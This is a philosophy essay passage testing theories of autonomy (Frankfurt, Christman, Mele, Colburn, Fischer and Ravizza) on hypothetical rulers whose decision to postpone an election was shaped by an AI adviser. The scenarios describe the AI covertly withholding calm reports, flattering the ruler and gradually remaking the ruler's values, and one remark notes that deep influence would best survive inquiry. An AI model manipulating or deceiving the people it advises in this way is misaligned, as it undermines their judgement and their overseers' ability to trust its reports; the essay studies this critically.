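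Watson holds that people can reject any of their values, but only from the standpoint of other values that they keep. They cannot step back from all of them at once and still have a point of view. This gives some protection against the regress, but only for a person's values as a whole, not for any single value. Buss and Westlund doubt that this is enough, since people seem able to distance themselves in thought from their value judgements and plans as well as from their highest-order desires. In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham extends the complaint to every account that privileges one part of the self, arguing that such accounts cannot explain why that part has authority over the rest. She instead treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on the richness and breadth of the perspective from which someone decides. By that measure, the steered ruler, who saw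 mostly alarming reports, would probably be less autonomous than the persuaded ruler.

Frankfurt's later work gives a better reply to the regress than his original one. He holds that people are identified by default with most of what goes on in their minds, and need a special effort only to reject something. If so, the regress stops, because the ruler's second-order desire needs no third-order desire to support it as long as nothing in the ruler opposes it. But a ruler may lack conflict because they thought carefully or because they never met a reason to think again, and an AI that withholds the calmer reports removes one such reason.

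### Rulers who act against their own judgement

Another objection is that people sometimes make decisions they think are wrong. A ruler might believe, all things considered, that the election should go ahead, but postpone it because campaigning is exhausting and two more years in office would be pleasant. The ruler's motive conflicts with their judgement, yet the decision seems to be theirs. Buss and Westlund conclude from weakness of will that self-government does not require inner harmony, since people can authorise actions they consider unjustified. If it did, every ruler who acted against their conscience would have an excuse.

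A defender of the endorsement test can reply that weakness is different from compulsion. The unwilling addict could not have resisted his craving, whereas the tired ruler could have refused to sign. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how strong the pull was and what the ruler was able to do, neither of which concerns endorsement. Watson concedes in a footnote that his contrast between values and desires does not separate weak will from compulsion. If the test finds a conflict, then, further inquiry should follow. The ruler who sent the draft back twice may have been able to send it back again, in which case they were weak and the decree is still theirs.

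Frankfurt has a different reply in some of these cases, because his later work allows a person to endorse a motive without judging that it is for the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe his example of a mother who concludes that she ought to give up her child for adoption, cannot do it, and may be glad that her need for the relationship stopped her. A ruler born in one of the two provinces might similarly judge that the vote should go ahead, find that they cannot put their home town at risk, and be glad of it. On Watson's account, the ruler's motive seems to conflict with their judgement about what to do, whereas Frankfurt's later account treats the decision as an expression of what they care about most. An assessor who relies on endorsement would need to state which version they are using.

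### Engineered endorsement

The most serious difficulty is the remade ruler, whose standards came from the AI. If an assessor asks whether the ruler wants the conviction to guide their decisions, the ruler will answer by those standards, so the answer is a product of the process the assessor is trying to judge.

Frankfurt denied that the origin of an identification matters. In his lectures he disagreed with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for their characters because they partly caused them. Frankfurt thought people become responsible by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused those attitudes. For him, our present effort to manage ourselves counts, "and not the story of how we came to be" in our situation.

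Frankfurt argues that causing a trait does not bind a person to it forever. A ruler who trained themselves to be ruthless, then renounced ruthlessness and struggled against it, would still be responsible for acquiring the trait but not for its persistence. If causing a trait isn't enough to keep it one's own, it is less obvious that a trait is foreign to a person because they didn't cause it. Frankfurt also thinks that outside causes limit our power but not our freedom. Causes that operate regardless of our wishes, or even chance, might produce someone whose desires are in complete harmony, and he sees no reason to call that person unfree.

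In 1971 he had also considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. He thought both people might be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither solely, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for turning it on. By the same reasoning, finding that the decree is the remade ruler's own would not clear anyone who had set the AI to produce it.

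The point about indifferent causes is open to challenge, because an AI that selects reports to produce a result is not indifferent to it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) discusses a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. The typical problem for these views is a variant of the case in which a natural force has the same effect as the manipulator. Suppose a fever had left the ruler with the same new standards. If the ruler would be just as self-governing after the fever as after a year with the AI, the AI's aims made no difference to the ruler's self-government. Frankfurt could say that the ruler is self-governing in both cases, and his critics could say in neither, so the comparison doesn't decide between them.

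Frankfurt's position is consistent, but it has an unwelcome consequence. The steered ruler might stop endorsing the conviction after seeing the logs, while the remade ruler would still endorse it. On his account, the ruler whom the AI changed most deeply has the most secure claim to have made their own decision. A developer who wanted an AI's influence to survive an inquiry would have a reason to make that influence deep.

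### Dworkin's requirement of independence

Gerald Dworkin at first tried to keep endorsement while ruling out cases like this one, by adding a requirement of procedural independence in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people who identify with their motives still lack autonomy if others have decisively influenced them in such a way that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". The remade and steered rulers would presumably fail this test. The persuaded ruler would pass. The consenting ruler is harder to place, since they asked for the influence.

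Whether Dworkin's requirement repairs the endorsement account depends on whether one wanted to keep Frankfurt's distinctive claim that only the present structure of a person's will counts. The requirement contradicts that claim, because two rulers with identical minds can receive different verdicts if their pasts differ. Endorsement becomes one of two conditions, which may well be an improvement, but the account is no longer purely about endorsement.

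The requirement is also close to circular, because under it a conviction isn't the ruler's own when we are unwilling to regard it as the ruler's own. Buss and Westlund see a similar difficulty in attempts to add historical conditions in general. The wording does no harm in a case of hypnosis, where everyone already agrees. But one member of an inquiry may regard the AI's selection of reports as manipulation, while another, who spent a career writing briefings, thinks all briefings are selective. Dworkin's wording gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

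By 1988 Dworkin had changed his mind. He now suggested that autonomous people need not identify with their motives, or endorse them, as long as they can change their preferences in light of uncompelled reflection and act on those preferences. On this view, the tired ruler, who signed against their own judgement, can still be autonomous because they could have changed course. Whether the remade ruler is autonomous would depend on whether they can still reconsider the postponement under their new standards, which their approval of the decree does not show.

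## Testing whether the ruler would disown the conviction on learning its history

A ruler can sincerely endorse a conviction without knowing where it came from. An obvious test is to tell them what the AI did. If they still stand by the conviction, their endorsement counts for more. The philosopher John Christman published an account of autonomy based on this idea in 1991, and has revised it substantially since another philosopher, Alfred Mele, criticised it in 1993.

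### The conditions of 1991

Christman's example is someone who comes home from a stay with a religious cult and does little but recite its creed. According to Jennings (1996), in *The concept of autonomy*, Christman thinks we doubt her autonomy because she had so little part in acquiring her new desires. The creed may be bizarre, but that doesn't explain the doubt, since people can arrive at bizarre religious beliefs on their own. The doubt remains even if she endorses her new desires, because she would do so anyway if the cult had worked on her thoroughly enough.

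Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman drew from such cases. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance was not (or would not have been) due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. their self-reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

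Christman's condition about resistance answers the complaint that endorsement accounts examine only a "time slice" of a person and ignore their past. Requiring all of a person's desires to fit together would not answer it. *Autonomy and Personal History* points out that a manipulator could install a coherent set of desires, or even direct an entire life coherently. The condition also concerns how a desire formed rather than the desire itself, so Christman does not have to explain what it means to identify with a desire.

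But a hypnotist could implant a desire and also make the person content with how they got it. The condition about inhibiting factors rules out this kind of contentment.

The requirement of minimal rationality is part of Christman's answer to the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's account, where each approval seems to need a further approval. According to Jennings, Christman replies that the regress arises only if the approval has to depend on a further preference. He makes it depend on the quality of the reflection instead, so a person who appraises the process rationally and with enough self-awareness needs no higher approval of that appraisal.

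People are minimally rational if they do not act on contradictions or mistaken inferences that they could easily bring to mind. They don't need good evidence. A ruler who expects fighting because of a few thin reports can meet this standard, but one who says that every regional vote ends in bloodshed, while remembering that the last two were peaceful, does not. Christman kept the standard low because he did not want self-government to depend on being clever. He also shared Isaiah Berlin's worry that people who equate freedom with reason will feel entitled to ignore what others actually want. That worry applies to rulers too, since a court with a stricter standard could dismiss any decree it found unreasonable as not really the ruler's decision.

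### Mele's objections and Christman's reply

Mele objected that Christman's conditions cover how a desire develops but not whether the person still governs it afterwards. In Mele's example, recounted in Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), an addiction specialist named Alice decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the craving, but she can't. She is no longer autonomous in having the desire, even though she developed it autonomously.

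The consenting ruler could end up like Alice. Suppose the provinces are quiet some months after the ruler signs the decree. The ruler wants to feel bound by the old promise again but can't, because the AI removed their scruples so effectively. The decision to sign might still have been their own, but a later decision to leave the decree in force might not be.

To deal with Alice, Mele proposed that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if they can shed it, or cannot shed it but do not rationally judge that they should. The second possibility allows for people with deep commitments, such as Martin Luther, who reportedly said he could do no other. Weimer thinks the condition is still too weak. He imagines Beth, another experimental addict, who has the willpower to quit if she decides to, but whose addiction prevents her from considering rationally whether she should. A ruler whose conviction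 has closed their mind is in Beth's position, and would satisfy Mele's condition for the wrong reason.

Mele also noticed that Christman required a person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too, and Mele thought this promising.

Christman and Mele also disagreed about inner conflict. Christman held that an irresistible desire threatens autonomy only if it is inconsistent with the person's other desires. A sprinter may be unable to stop herself from running at the starting pistol, but running is what she came to do. Mele supposes that a shout gives her a faint wish to stay put, and that she has a considered policy of ignoring shouts because spectators have played pranks before. Her desires now conflict, but this does not undermine her autonomy. Similarly, a ruler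 who feels a pang about the delayed vote, and long ago decided how to treat such pangs, has not lost control of the decision.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, suggests that defects of motivation we can describe without referring to a person's history are closer to a lack of positive freedom, the power to put one's desires to good effect. He could say this about Alice, but an assessor would then have two findings instead of the single one Mele wanted.

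In his reply, Christman also concedes that his account had not solved two difficulties. The first is that it depends on what a person would have done if they had reflected, which irrelevant accidents can affect. A ruler who would have been furious to read the AI's logs on a quiet morning might, on the morning after a bombing, have forgiven anything it had done to alert them to danger. The second is that people can value a trait but dislike how they acquired it. Christman says that he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. If he would have resisted those methods, the 1991 conditions seem to imply that he lacks autonomy with respect to his playing, which is hard to believe.

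### From resistance to alienation

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later replaced resistance with disowning in his test for autonomy. A person lacks autonomy with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make them disown it. He gives the example of a woman who discovers that she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her disown her devotion, her autonomy is in question.

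The test depends on her attitude to the trait in light of its origin, rather than her attitude to the origin itself. Christman says he might think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept how he turned out. This deals with the piano case, since a pianist who resents the lessons can still be glad to play.

A person who is alienated from a trait dislikes it, feels constricted by it as if by an outside force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. Merely having reservations about it is not enough. Christman thinks some inner conflict is normal and perhaps healthy, so he does not require the wholeheartedness that Frankfurt came to emphasise. But he requires that people be able to change the traits they are alienated from, and this requirement applies to Alice.

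Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the fullest version of the test, which Christman published in 2009. It requires that "sustained critical reflection" on a trait, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of its history, would not lead the person to feel and judge that the trait has no place in an acceptable story of their own life. Nothing may distort the reflection. Quante objects that Christman contrasts deep alienation with wholehearted endorsement and says too little about the range between them. An assessor should expect many reactions in that range. After reading the logs, a ruler might say that they wish they had reached their view some other way and feel less sure of it now, but don't want to give it up. On the most natural reading of Christman, this ruler passes because they are uneasy but not deeply alienated.

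### A disclosure procedure

Christman offers a definition of autonomy rather than a procedure for inquiries, but one can turn his later version into a procedure fairly directly:

1. Establish how the conviction developed, from the logs, the reports available at the time and the ruler's earlier statements.
2. Describe this history to the ruler accurately.
3. Let them think about it without the AI, on several occasions and in different company.
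4. Record whether they keep the conviction or repudiate it, and why.

The way an assessor describes the history can decide how the ruler responds. The assessor could tell the steered ruler that an AI manipulated them for a year, or that it put security reports first, as many chiefs of staff do, and the ruler would probably react differently to each. It is safer to say which reports arrived, which of them the ruler saw and in what order, and which remarks the AI praised. The ruler should also learn how human staff used to select reports, because ordinary selection can look sinister to someone who has never seen it laid out. If the logs have gaps, the assessor should say so.

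The ruler may not judge even an accurate description fairly. Christman cites psychological research in which people find flaws in unflattering evidence about themselves and accept claims that fit how they already see themselves. A ruler who is proud of their judgement will be tempted to reply that they would have postponed the election anyway. Their behaviour afterwards is better evidence than their reply. If they sent for the missing reports and asked lawyers how to revoke the decree, that would suggest they had disowned the conviction.

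Reflection can also weaken a sound commitment. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. The announcement may damage the relationship even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever. Similarly, a ruler might begin to doubt a conviction merely because an official inquiry has singled it out. An assessor could check for this by repeating the questioning with a conviction the ruler held before the AI arrived. If the ruler wavers about that one too, the questioning itself may have caused the doubt.

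Christman also doesn't say how long reflection must last. An hour is too short because the ruler may still be angry or embarrassed, and a year may be too long because by then they will be reacting to how the postponement turned out. A reasonable rule is to stop when the ruler gives much the same answer, for much the same reasons, on several occasions. A historian studying a dead ruler has to infer the answer from comparable episodes. If the ruler once dismissed a trusted aide for withholding bad news and reversed the decisions that followed, they would probably have treated the AI's work the same way.

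The procedure needs an adjustment for beliefs. In a note to his 1991 paper, Christman left open whether his model applied to them. In 1993 he wrote that his focus on desires had been too narrow, and hoped the model could also cover values, character traits and "many other cognitive and psychological states". But people can give up a belief without being alienated from it. If the persuaded ruler reads a convincing new report that the provinces are calm, they will stop expecting violence, but nobody would conclude that the old belief had never been theirs.

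An assessor therefore has to find out whether the ruler is rejecting the belief because of its history or because of new evidence. A ruler who reads the missing reports learns about the AI and the provinces at once, which can easily mix the two reasons. It would be better to first explain how the AI chose the reports, without revealing what the missing ones contained. If the ruler then says they can no longer rely on their belief, its history has undermined it. They can read the missing reports afterward.

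### Applying the procedure to the five rulers

The persuaded ruler passes easily, because they already know nearly everything in the history and approve of it. The dependent ruler also passes, because their conviction developed in the same way and they lost their staff and other sources only afterwards. But an assessor would have to bring them the account of this history from outside the government, because everything else they read comes through the AI.

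The steered ruler fails this test. Under the 1991 conditions this follows directly, because the ruler believes that an honest adviser presents both sides, and they would have resisted the steering if they had noticed it. The later version needs another step because objecting to the process is not the same as disowning the conviction. The pianist can enjoy the skill despite the unpleasant teacher, but the ruler's belief about fighting depends on the reports behind it. Once the ruler learns that the AI chose those reports to alarm them, they have no reason to trust the belief. They would also see that some of their eagerness to postpone came from calculated praise. If they then read everything and concluded that fighting was likely after all, that conviction would be their own, but they signed because of the earlier one.

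The consenting ruler passes, although the AI used the same methods on them. Christman argued in 1991 that for any process that seems to subvert autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. His example, as Jennings reports it, is a smoker who chooses hypnosis to quit. The ruler has more trouble meeting the requirement that reflection involve no self-deception, because they arranged to stop thinking about a reason against their own policy. But they did so knowingly, and could describe the arrangement accurately on the day they signed. They would have failed if they had told themselves that the AI was only keeping them informed.

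### Whether the remade ruler's reflection was impaired

The remade ruler reads the whole history, including the concealment, and approves. They are not alienated from the conviction, so they pass the bare disclosure test. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman criticised a similar test for letting such people pass. By his account, Robert Young held that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning what produced it. Christman objected that conditioning can be strong enough to control what people identify with even after disclosure. He clearly did not want such people to pass, and he excludes them by requiring that nothing distort the reflection.

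He describes distorting factors as ones that guarantee a particular result, such as torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and schooling that severely limits people's chances to raise questions. The remade ruler can concentrate and is not afraid. But they now think that a strong leader should not hear reports that weaken the leader's resolve, so when they learn that the AI withheld such reports, they regard it as good service. They therefore cannot see the withholding as a reason to disown the conviction, though it is the fact most likely to make another ruler do so.

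A defender of the remade ruler could reply that everyone judges their own history by the standards they now hold. The persuaded ruler approves of open argument, so they naturally approve of a history of open argument. People can also choose to stop listening without losing their autonomy. Jennings suggests that a novice who joins the Jesuits may vow obedience autonomously, even though superiors will then make many important choices for them.

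The comparison with the persuaded ruler is weaker than it looks, because the persuaded ruler would have disowned their conviction if the logs had shown that the AI hid reports. An assessor should find out whether the remade ruler would reject any history on similar grounds. The remade ruler's new standard, that good advisers protect a leader's resolve, gives them a reason to reject the actual history. At the start of the year they had resolved to hold the election on time, and the AI then weakened that resolve with a stream of reports, so by the new standard it was a bad adviser for several months.

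The ruler might answer that their earlier resolve was a mistake and deserved to be weakened. But then they are no longer applying the standard about resolve. They approve of the process because it led them to favour postponement, which is the conviction under test. If they cannot see this problem when someone points it out, or cannot keep their mind on it, that is good evidence that their reflection falls below even Christman's minimal standard, and they should fail the test.

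This argument might not work against a ruler whose convictions the AI had changed more thoroughly. Such a ruler might believe that an adviser should use whatever means work to lead a ruler to the right policy. They could apply this standard consistently to other leaders, and to cases in which the AI pushed the ruler towards policies they dislike. An assessor would need a stricter standard of reflection to fail this ruler, such as a willingness to hear contrary evidence, but many ordinary politicians would fail that too. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* describes a general dilemma in which minimal standards of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while stricter ones are too demanding to match our intuitions about who is autonomous.

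The assessor could instead say that the ruler's reflection is impaired because hidden influence produced the standards they reflect with. I expect few people would find this unappealing, but it makes the hypothetical reflection redundant. Quante observes that when someone reflects without feeling the alienation that seems appropriate, and we blame distorting factors, those factors decide the case. Weimer raises a related worry about psychological twins, who have identical minds but very different pasts. Suppose another ruler came to the same standards through thirty years in a hard-line party. Both rulers might calmly accept either history as their own, so their reactions to disclosure would not distinguish them. Weimer suspects that only an account that judges the histories directly can distinguish them.

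### Which version of the ruler should reflect

A year earlier, in the first months, the remade ruler still wanted both sides of a question and would have resisted the AI's methods if they had noticed them. So they probably fail the 1991 conditions, which concern resistance while the desire was developing. They pass the later test because it relies on their attitudes after the change. Christman's solution to the piano case therefore makes the remade ruler's case harder to deal with.

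The assessor could give the decision to the ruler's earlier self, from before the AI arrived. It would be unfair to ask whether that earlier self agreed with postponement, since four of the five did not, and by that test nobody could ever autonomously change their mind. It is more sensible to ask whether they would have accepted this process as a way of changing their mind. The persuaded and dependent rulers' earlier selves would have accepted open argument, and the consenting ruler's earlier self requested the influence. The steered and remade rulers' earlier selves would have objected.

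This version gives attractive verdicts on the five rulers, but in other cases it puts too much weight on a ruler's earlier views. A ruler might despise the opposition and refuse to meet them until a coalition crisis forces both sides to spend a month in the same room. Suppose the ruler comes out with more respect for their opponents and a habit of listening. Their earlier self would have rejected the process, yet they seem to govern themselves at least as well as before.

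Christman's later test avoids this problem by taking the person's own present point of view, but Quante argues that it leaves another. The imagined reflection may be shaped by manipulation if it uses the person's actual psychology, and if it instead uses general standards that seem plausible to an observer, it risks no longer reflecting the person whose autonomy is in question. An assessor can reduce the difficulty by asking whether the ruler would accept the process both as they were when they signed and as they were before the influence began. If the answer is yes at both times, the case is fairly secure. If the answers differ, the assessor has to judge whether the change in the ruler was itself acceptable, which telling the ruler the conviction's history cannot settle.

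### Covert influence

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) offers a test that does not depend on the ruler's approval. Colburn holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable, which requires their commitments to be independent as well as endorsed. A commitment is not independent if its explanation is covert, meaning that the explanation would no longer hold if the person knew about it. Being unaware of the explanation does not by itself undermine independence, because people are unaware of the causes of many harmless preferences.

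Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream. They think they want it because it tastes good. If the manager tells them about the advertisements, some may still want it, but the explanation changes, because they either find reasons of their own or are left with an unwanted craving.

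The steered ruler's conviction was covert in this sense. The alarming reports persuaded them only because they took the reports for a fair sample, and the praise worked only because they thought it sincere. The persuaded and dependent rulers heard open arguments that did not need secrecy to persuade them. Colburn also discusses someone who cannot change their own preferences openly and asks an expert in covert techniques to do it. He says the technique may be covert even though the decision to use it is not, which fits the consenting ruler well.

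The remade ruler is more complicated, because by the day of the signature the AI no longer needed to hide anything. Colburn's test concerns what explains a commitment, and here the explanation includes the earlier months. If an assessor looked only at the day of the signature, the ruler would seem to pass, having been merely unaware of the influence. But the ruler who once wanted both sides of a question would not have come to fear fighting, or to despise balanced advice, if they had known what the AI was doing. Their new standards therefore have a covert explanation too. Colburn argues that higher-order preferences can be covertly explained, and uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who wants to have only obedient desires, perhaps because her society offered independent women so little.

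On this reading the remade ruler fails the test, even though they approve after disclosure. I think this handles the case better than Christman's later test, because the assessor has to show that the influence depended on secrecy when it took effect, rather than that a calm and articulate ruler is incapable of reflection. That is still a claim about what would have happened, but the records may contain evidence for it. For instance, if an aide showed the ruler a calm report in March, and the ruler then spoke of keeping the election date until the AI's next few briefings, secrecy probably mattered.

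Colburn's proposal has drawbacks too. He presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence but leaves open whether it is sufficient. An AI might announce every morning that it had left out the calmer reports, until the ruler, worn down, stopped asking for them. None of this would be covert, but one could reasonably doubt that the resulting conviction was the ruler's own. The proposal also treats much human influence as a threat to independence, since a courtier's flattery usually works only while the ruler believes it. Colburn might accept this, as he already thinks covert techniques are endemic in advertising. An assessor who agrees with him should apply the same test to the ruler's ministers.

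## Testing whether the ruler's judgement was bypassed or disabled

An AI that openly wears a ruler down may leave them unable to judge its advice, even though it hides nothing. Telling the ruler how they came to their conviction would achieve little, because they already know. An assessor would do better to examine the ruler's ability to weigh reasons, and whether the AI used that ability, bypassed it or damaged it.

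An influence bypasses someone's judgement if it changes their attitudes without engaging their capacity to assess those attitudes. Alfred Mele, whose criticisms helped change Christman's account, made bypassing central to his own account of autonomy in *Autonomous Agents* (1995).

### Ann and Beth

Cyr retells Mele's best-known example, about two philosophers, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth (not the addict in Weimer's example) is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase the values that compete with it. Beth then stays at the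 office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she would not otherwise have done.

Beth now has the same values as Ann, yet many people think that Ann's decision to work long hours is her own and Beth's is not. If they are right, the difference must lie in how each woman came to value the work.

The remade ruler resembles Beth, since both approve of their lives by standards that someone else gave them. But the brainwashers acted on Beth directly, whereas the AI spent a year influencing what the ruler read and heard. Someone who draws a sensible conclusion from slanted reports has still used their judgement. It is therefore harder to say whether the AI bypassed the ruler's judgement than whether the brainwashers bypassed Beth's.

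### Mele's conditions

Das (2018), in *A Critique of Alfred R Mele's Work on Autonomous Agents*, reports that Mele counts a person as psychologically autonomous if:

1. none of their motives is compelled;
2. their beliefs are conducive to informed deliberation about all matters that concern them;
3. they deliberate reliably.

Mele designed these conditions for compatibilists, who think that people can govern themselves even if earlier causes determine everything they do. He wanted to exclude covert control, in which someone arranges what a person wants to do without ever forcing them to do it. The conditions therefore rule out tampering with a person's motives, information or ability to deliberate. On Mele's account, meeting them all is sufficient for autonomy but not necessary, so a ruler who fails to meet them might still be self-governing.

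Weimer calls a motive "compelled" if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life, and as a result they are practically unable to shed it. These capacities include assessing and revising one's values. A person is practically unable to shed a motive if nothing they could voluntarily do would free them of it and nothing else is likely to.

Mele allows two exceptions. Bypassing does not count if the person arranged it. A motive is also not compelled if the person has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support identifying with it. This second exception does not apply if those attitudes also came from bypassing that the person did not ask for, and the person cannot shed them.

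The persuaded ruler meets all of Mele's conditions. The dependent ruler also meets them on the day of signing, provided the AI has kept passing on what matters.

The steered ruler probably has no compelled motives. The praise may have bypassed their judgement, because it made them keener to postpone the election without giving them a reason to. But they would probably lose much of that keenness if they saw the logs, so they are not stuck with it. The hidden selection of reports influenced them through their judgement, by giving it a misleading sample. Because they saw mostly the alarming reports, they could not deliberate in an informed way about the risk of fighting.

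That failure does not prove that the decision was someone else's. Othello was badly informed too, and Iago chose what he saw and heard, yet Buss and Westlund count the killing as Othello's own. An assessor can use Mele's conditions to show that the persuaded ruler's decision was the ruler's own. To show that the steered ruler's decision was not, the assessor needs a further argument about what it means for someone else to choose the evidence.

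The verdict on the remade ruler depends on whether they can still give up their new standards. If their new dislike of balanced advice keeps out everything that might change their mind, they may be practically unable to give it up. An assessor should also look at the ruler's earlier attitudes. A ruler who had always admired leaders who refused to hear bad news might fall under Mele's second exception, but this ruler used to want to hear both sides of every question.

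The consenting ruler falls under the exception for arrangements, so their new firmness is not compelled, even if they can't now undo it. But that exception covers only motives. Das's summary has no similar exception for information, and the ruler spent several weeks reading material that the AI had chosen to suit them. The best reply is that the ruler had decided to postpone the vote before any of this began and could still consult the other sources.

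In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) defends a narrower condition under which someone is definitely not responsible for an action. The person was responsible for having values that for years ruled out even a desire to act that way. Manipulation they did not consent to then suddenly and radically changed those values, leaving them either unable to act otherwise or able to do so only because of other values the manipulation also produced. His example is an exceptionally nice person who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. The remade ruler does not meet this condition, because their values changed over a year and had never ruled out wanting to delay an election. They might still lack responsibility on other grounds.

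Mele's condition requires that a responsible person lack a bad history, but it doesn't require a good one. He supports this with a thought experiment about Athena, who comes into existence fully formed, with beliefs and values that she can shed at will. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no history. An inquiry that followed Mele would therefore look for evidence of disqualifying manipulation rather than ask the ruler to prove that their convictions had developed well.

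### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

Mele's account concerns how well people reason from what they already believe and want. Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguish such accounts from those that require people to respond to the reasons there really are. A ruler who reasons impeccably from false reports can still fail to meet that requirement.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most detailed account of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It is an account of moral responsibility, but Buss and Westlund also treat it as an account of autonomy. Fischer and Ravizza look at the mechanism that actually led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or an irresistible urge. They ask what the person would have done in other circumstances if the same mechanism had been at work.

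The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. A ruler relying on it must recognise reasons to act otherwise, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an outsider could understand and that is at least partly grounded in reality. Suppose a ruler says that ten likely deaths at the polls would be a reason to delay a vote, but a hundred would not. An outsider could not understand this pattern and would doubt that the ruler was weighing deaths at all.

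The requirement about acting on reasons is much weaker. It requires only one possible situation in which the mechanism would lead the person to act otherwise because of a sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza made it weak because people often see a good reason and ignore it, and they are no less responsible when they do. The tired ruler who postpones an election against their own judgement has adequately recognised the reasons. But the requirement may be too weak. A ruler who would withdraw the decree only if the capital were on fire would satisfy it, and most people would hesitate to call that ruler open to reason.

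The mechanism must also be the person's own. According to Mele, Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, people must see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment, and they must base these beliefs appropriately on evidence. All five rulers seem to meet this condition, but a ruler who said that the AI decides and they merely sign might not.

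Mele doubts that it matters how people came to see themselves as responsible for what they do. He imagines Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and now thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would say the surgery means he deserves none. If Mele is right, an assessor need not investigate how a ruler came to feel responsible for their decrees.

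### Ten objections to the decree

An investigator could apply the account to the steered ruler by listing objections to the decree. For each objection, the investigator would find out whether the ruler would recognise it as a reason if told about it, whether it would change the decision, and whether the AI ever passed it on. The answers below are invented.

| Objection | Would recognise it | Would change the decision | AI passes it on |
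|---|---|---|---|
| Recent reports describe both provinces as calm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both governors think their police can protect the polls | Yes | Yes | No |
| A three-month delay would give observers time to arrive | Yes | Yes | No |
| An armed group threatens to fight if the vote does not go ahead | Yes | Yes | No |
| A court may strike down the decree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign lenders may hold back a loan | Yes | No | Yes |
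| The ruler promised an election on time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newspapers abroad will call the ruler a dictator | Yes | No | Yes |
| New ballots will cost money | Yes | No | Yes |
| The opposition has already paid for its campaign | No | No | Yes |

The ruler would recognise nine of the ten objections, and four of them would change the decision. The ruler is therefore responsive to reasons on Fischer and Ravizza's account. But the ruler hears only the six objections that would not change the decision. Cabinet minutes would show the ruler considering the court, the lenders and the broken promise, and giving a sensible answer to each. The AI could get the decree signed without damaging the ruler's judgement, as long as it knew which four objections to leave out.

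Whether the ruler passes depends on what counts as the mechanism. The ruler's own deliberation responds to reasons very well, but the whole process that produced the decree, including the AI's selection of news, does not, because news of calm provinces would never have reached the ruler. Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for where a mechanism begins and ends. The wider reading fits the question about rulers better, because rulers govern largely by responding to events they hear about from other people. But it also counts against any ruler with a bad chief of staff, and an assessor who adopts it should be ready to say so.

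An investigator has to take some care over the middle columns, because two objections that would not change the decision separately might change it together. A ruler who has already signed may also dismiss an objection to avoid admitting a mistake, so how they responded to similar objections in earlier years is better evidence. People can also weigh the same objection differently, so the persuaded ruler could have heard all ten objections and signed anyway, and their decision would be no less responsive.

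The remade ruler is likely to do worse. They would recognise the objections about courts and loans, but they would accept alarming reports about the provinces and expect a good adviser to withhold calm ones, so they would not be weighing the evidence. Weimer makes a similar point about Martin Luther. If someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages behind his views, and he had been unable to take it in, we would begin to doubt that he still governed his own convictions.

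The consenting ruler may also respond less well than before to the promise they made. Fischer and Ravizza can deal with this by tracing responsibility back to the ruler's choice to ask the AI to quiet their doubts, since their judgement was working then. People do the same with a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly but chose to drink.

### Acting for one's own reasons

The AI may have left out the four objections without anyone telling it to. In the study of conversations with Claude, users tended to favour those with more potential to distort their views, so an AI trained to earn a ruler's good ratings might learn to omit whatever annoyed the ruler. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, discusses a similar problem with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He argues that this should not be called manipulation, because manipulation requires an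 intention that is hard to find in a company or an algorithm. He compares it instead to negligence. A housing company whose building collapses on its tenants is in the wrong whatever it intended, and so is a company that predictably and avoidably puts its users' autonomy at risk.

Graff sets two conditions for an autonomous life. People must be able to act for considerations that really count in favour of what they do, and their reasons must fit their broader commitments and plans. An algorithm can weaken a person's ability to meet either condition, or leave that ability intact but make it hard to use.

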